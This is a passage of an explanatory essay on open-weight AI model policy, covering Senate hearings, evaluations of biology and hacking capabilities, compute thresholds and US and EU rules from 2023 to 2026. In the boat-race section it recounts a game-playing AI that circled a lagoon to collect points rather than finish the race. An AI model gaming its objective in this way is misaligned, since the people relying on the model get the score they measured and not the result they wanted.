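By 2025 the developers were less confident. That May, Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4, a closed model, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons. In August OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, after testing a copy it had deliberately made more dangerous. That copy was still less capable in biology than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly ahead of existing open models. Using marginal risk as a rule for releases has a weakness, however, because if every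 developer measures its model against the last one published, each step can look small while the total danger keeps growing.

CAISI's 2026 assessment found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than those American models, but not whether it would help anyone carry out an attack.

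### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is much stronger, because researchers can watch a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

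These simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could breach a well-protected company's network. AISI also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI later found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, scored 32%.

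The gap closed further within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used the delay to test the model with vetted security partners before releasing the weights. In September, according to the House report, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

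The House report also describes a real-world attack, in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. Public reports cited by the chairmen said the attacker used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attack resembles the assault on financial institutions that Warner feared, although it involved break-ins rather than false information. It is hard to say how much the open model contributed, because a skilled attacker might have succeeded without it.

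LeCun's argument that defenders outnumber attackers depends partly on whether defenders have time to prepare. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation period, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A bank must test a repair and install it across all its systems, while an intruder may need only one machine the bank missed. Defenders can download an open model too, and some will use it well, but attackers get it at the same time.

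## Who should decide whether a model is released

At the hearing, Warner asked whether companies alone should weigh the risks and benefits of releasing a model, since they might not share the public's long-term goals. LeCun thought the law should regulate the products companies build with AI. Ding and Jensen wanted outsiders to examine the models themselves, and Alstott, at the other hearing, wanted the government to be able to stop a release. Federal policy has since mostly left the decision to developers, especially for open-weight models.

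### Warner's comparison with social media

Warner told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Meta's tests of Llama 2 seemed appropriate, then imagined similar tests of the original Facebook. He suggested that Facebook would have passed a test of whether it brought people together, but that testers would probably not have foreseen its effects on users' mental health or Russia's use of bots to exploit the platform.

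A government inspector might have missed those problems too, so the comparison doesn't show that regulators would test better than companies. It better supports the case for being able to correct mistakes after release. Facebook could change its website when problems emerged, even if it did so slowly, but Meta could not do the same with Llama 2 once it was released.

LeCun replied that this was why regulations existed, citing driver-assistance systems and software for analysing medical images as examples. Warner pointed out that Congress had done nothing about social media, even though the companies had said they would accept rules. LeCun said the companies had failed to predict some side effects, perhaps through naivety, but had fixed most problems as soon as they could. Warner concluded that LeCun still mostly wanted to leave the decision to the companies.

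Regulating products would cover many uses of an open model. A company that built a diagnostic tool on Llama 2 would have to satisfy the medical regulator. But somebody who downloads the model to write malware isn't marketing a product, so no product regulator would review the malware. Ding told Cornyn that rules for each sector were a good starting point, but he put language models in a "murky area" because their risks were hard to compare with those of older industries.

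LeCun also wanted governments to agree on common standards for transparency and red-teaming, and he praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and six other companies had made at the White House in July 2023. These included a promise to protect model weights. In its response to that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, Meta (2023) described this promise as covering "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The promise therefore did not stop a company from publishing its weights.

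The same response illustrates Warner's concern about self-assessment. Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". It gave no figures there. Outsiders could test the model themselves only after its release.

### The boat race and structured access

Ding didn't think companies should be solely responsible for safety, even if they meant well. He gave the example of an AI program playing a boat-racing game. Its programmers had specified its goal badly, and Ding said it found that the quickest way to collect points was to crash the boat immediately.

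OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that played CoastRunners, a game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. This strategy also led it to catch fire, hit other boats and go the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

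Ding's main point still holds after the correction, because the developers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. But the example is weak evidence for outside testing, since OpenAI itself found and published the fault. It also doesn't favour closed models, which can learn the wrong goal too.

Ding proposed structured access as a remedy, crediting the idea to his former colleague Toby Shevlane. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as letting people use a system at arm's length, usually through the cloud. The developer limits what people can do with the system and prevents them from modifying it to get around those limits. A developer that publishes its weights gives up both kinds of control.

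Ding suggested that laboratories like Meta's could also give outside researchers access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The researchers could then follow how its abilities and behaviour developed. This would provide, before release, some of the scrutiny that LeCun wanted from openness. However, the company would still choose the researchers and could ignore what they found.

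### Jensen's FDA for AI

Jensen proposed something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. He imagined a system of "AI assurance" in which developers would have to report certain facts about their models and inspectors could check and certify them. He was not usually keen on new bureaucracies, and thought the job might go to an existing body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

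He expected it to take at least a generation to settle what companies should report, but Meta released Llama 3 seven months after the hearing. The comparison with medicines also fails after approval, because a company can withdraw a drug from sale when patients report side effects but can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Inspectors of an open-weight model would therefore have to find every serious problem before release, and Warner doubted anyone could do that.

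### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott agreed with LeCun up to a point. He told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's subcommittee that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medicine. But he said no part of government had clear authority over an AI system that was predictably going to get millions of people killed. In his written statement, Alstott made six recommendations:

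1. Owners of computing clusters that could train powerful models, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, should report them to the government, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large job.
2. Developers of powerful models should protect them from theft and leaks during and after training. This could apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
3. Independent assessors should examine these models before and during training and again before release. The government could hold back unsafe ones until the developer had fixed the problems.
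4. Companies and public bodies should have a safe harbour in which to share safety and security problems.
5. Companies that make genetic material to order, or sell machines for making it, should verify their customers.
6. Somebody should screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease.

Only the third could directly stop an open release. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and said the government could give a model "a green light or a red light". The assessors would consider whether the model "or its proliferation" threatened national security, so a model might be acceptable on its owner's servers but too dangerous to publish. He suggested that an independent agency or the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy could hold this power.

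### Which open models would a computing threshold catch?

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers estimate the total for training a language model by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. The six consists of about two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For the largest version of Llama 2, this gives:

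6 × 70 billion weights × 2 trillion tokens ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

Alstott's threshold was more than 100 times higher. He described it as several times larger than any AI system yet made, so the review he proposed would not have applied to the models LeCun was defending. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of Alstott's.

| Open-weight model | Approximate training operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
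|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, largest version (July 2023) | 8 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (July 2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3, on which the company built R1, falls below both thresholds. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. Computing power is a convenient measure for regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is an increasingly poor guide to a model's ability as training methods improve.

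### Government policy, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, six weeks after the hearing. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including who held the weights and the results of red-team tests (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision then usual in training. That was ten times the size Alstott had suggested.

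Companies had to report, but they did not need permission to release a model. For models with widely available weights, Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and study the benefits and risks, including how easily users could remove safeguards.

In its March 2024 submission to this study, Meta wrote that developers must remain able to decide how open to make each part of a model. It wanted NIST to standardise the tests and set thresholds to guide companies' release decisions. Meta argued that American restrictions would leave a gap for other countries to fill, and compared them to the export controls on encryption that the government had later rolled back. It also gave examples of its own restraint, such as limiting access to Audiobox, a model for generating speech and sound, because people might use it to impersonate someone's voice.

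The NTIA published the study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence of marginal risk was not enough to justify restricting weights. It recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting future ones if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. This was close to what Meta wanted, but the agency had received more than 300 comments, so the resemblance does not prove that Meta persuaded it.

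The European Union's AI Act became law the following month, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. It excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers and reduce them, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. The Commission has said that a licence with a user limit, like Llama 2's, does not count as open source.

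California came closest to restricting open releases in the United States. Its bill SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, and would have banned developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling catastrophic harm. Developers would also have remained responsible for versions that other people had modified cheaply, which would have been a much heavier burden for companies that publish their weights. LeCun campaigned against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not let the state block releases.

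In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights, which applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January. Three days later he signed an order directing agencies to identify actions taken under Biden's order that obstructed the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them (Federal Register, 2025). His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models for their value to business, research and American influence abroad. On Warner's question, the plan stated that developers should decide whether and how to release their models.

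### Reviewing closed models and exempting open ones

Growing concern about hacking brought back some government review in 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine an advanced model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The research service noted that the order does not require developers to get a licence and would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

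On 4 August officials showed the companies how the reviews would work. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that American open-weight models were exempt. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the reviews would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

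Reviewing closed models first makes sense for a small staff if the best American open models are much weaker. But it reverses Alstott's priorities, because the government examines models that an owner can still correct or withdraw and skips those that nobody can recall. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That would not have worked with an open model.

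Official enthusiasm for open weights also has limits. Later in August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The omission does not restrict open models, but it is somewhat at odds with the Action Plan.

### Meta's change of course and LeCun's departure

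Meta's policy has become more cautious since LeCun testified. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open-source AI to accompany Llama 3.1. Meta still decides for itself whether to release a model, but under a framework it adopted in February 2025, it would not release one that it judged to pose a high risk of catastrophic harm, and would stop developing one that it judged to pose a critical risk.

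Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but held back the largest, Behemoth. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory. Meta did not publish the weights, but said it hoped to open future versions.

Besides safety, cost was another possible reason to withhold a model. In its 2024 submission, Meta had warned that publishing a model might not make business sense, since training the next generation could cost more than $1 billion. This is a problem for LeCun's argument as well as for Warner's. LeCun wanted future AI assistants to be open but did not want the law to require it, which would leave companies free to stop publishing their models.

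LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start the company that became AMI Labs. The reason he gave was to continue his research on world models, not to protest against closed models. He still defended open models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude in an attack, and Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. LeCun replied that people were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence", the phrase he had used with Ossoff two years before. Claude is a closed model, so the attack was not in itself evidence against open ones.

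### Did the hearing influence policy?

The timing of the hearing is not enough to show that it influenced policy. Biden's executive order followed within six weeks and included Alstott's figure of 10²⁶ operations, but it does not mention either hearing. The White House commitments that LeCun praised predated his testimony by two months.

There is better evidence that Alstott's employer, RAND, influenced the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting it. This makes it less likely that the shared threshold was a coincidence, but it suggests that the influence came through direct work with the administration rather than testimony before a Senate subcommittee. The link between the order and the NTIA's study is much clearer, because the order required the study and Meta wrote its submission in response.

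King asked the witnesses for a short list of problems that Congress should address, which gave them a more direct way to influence legislation. Ding and Jensen promised to send suggestions. The contents page of the printed record lists Meta's later answers to the committee but nothing further from Ding or Jensen. Officials and legislators later took up arguments made at the hearing, but there is no proof that they did so because of it.
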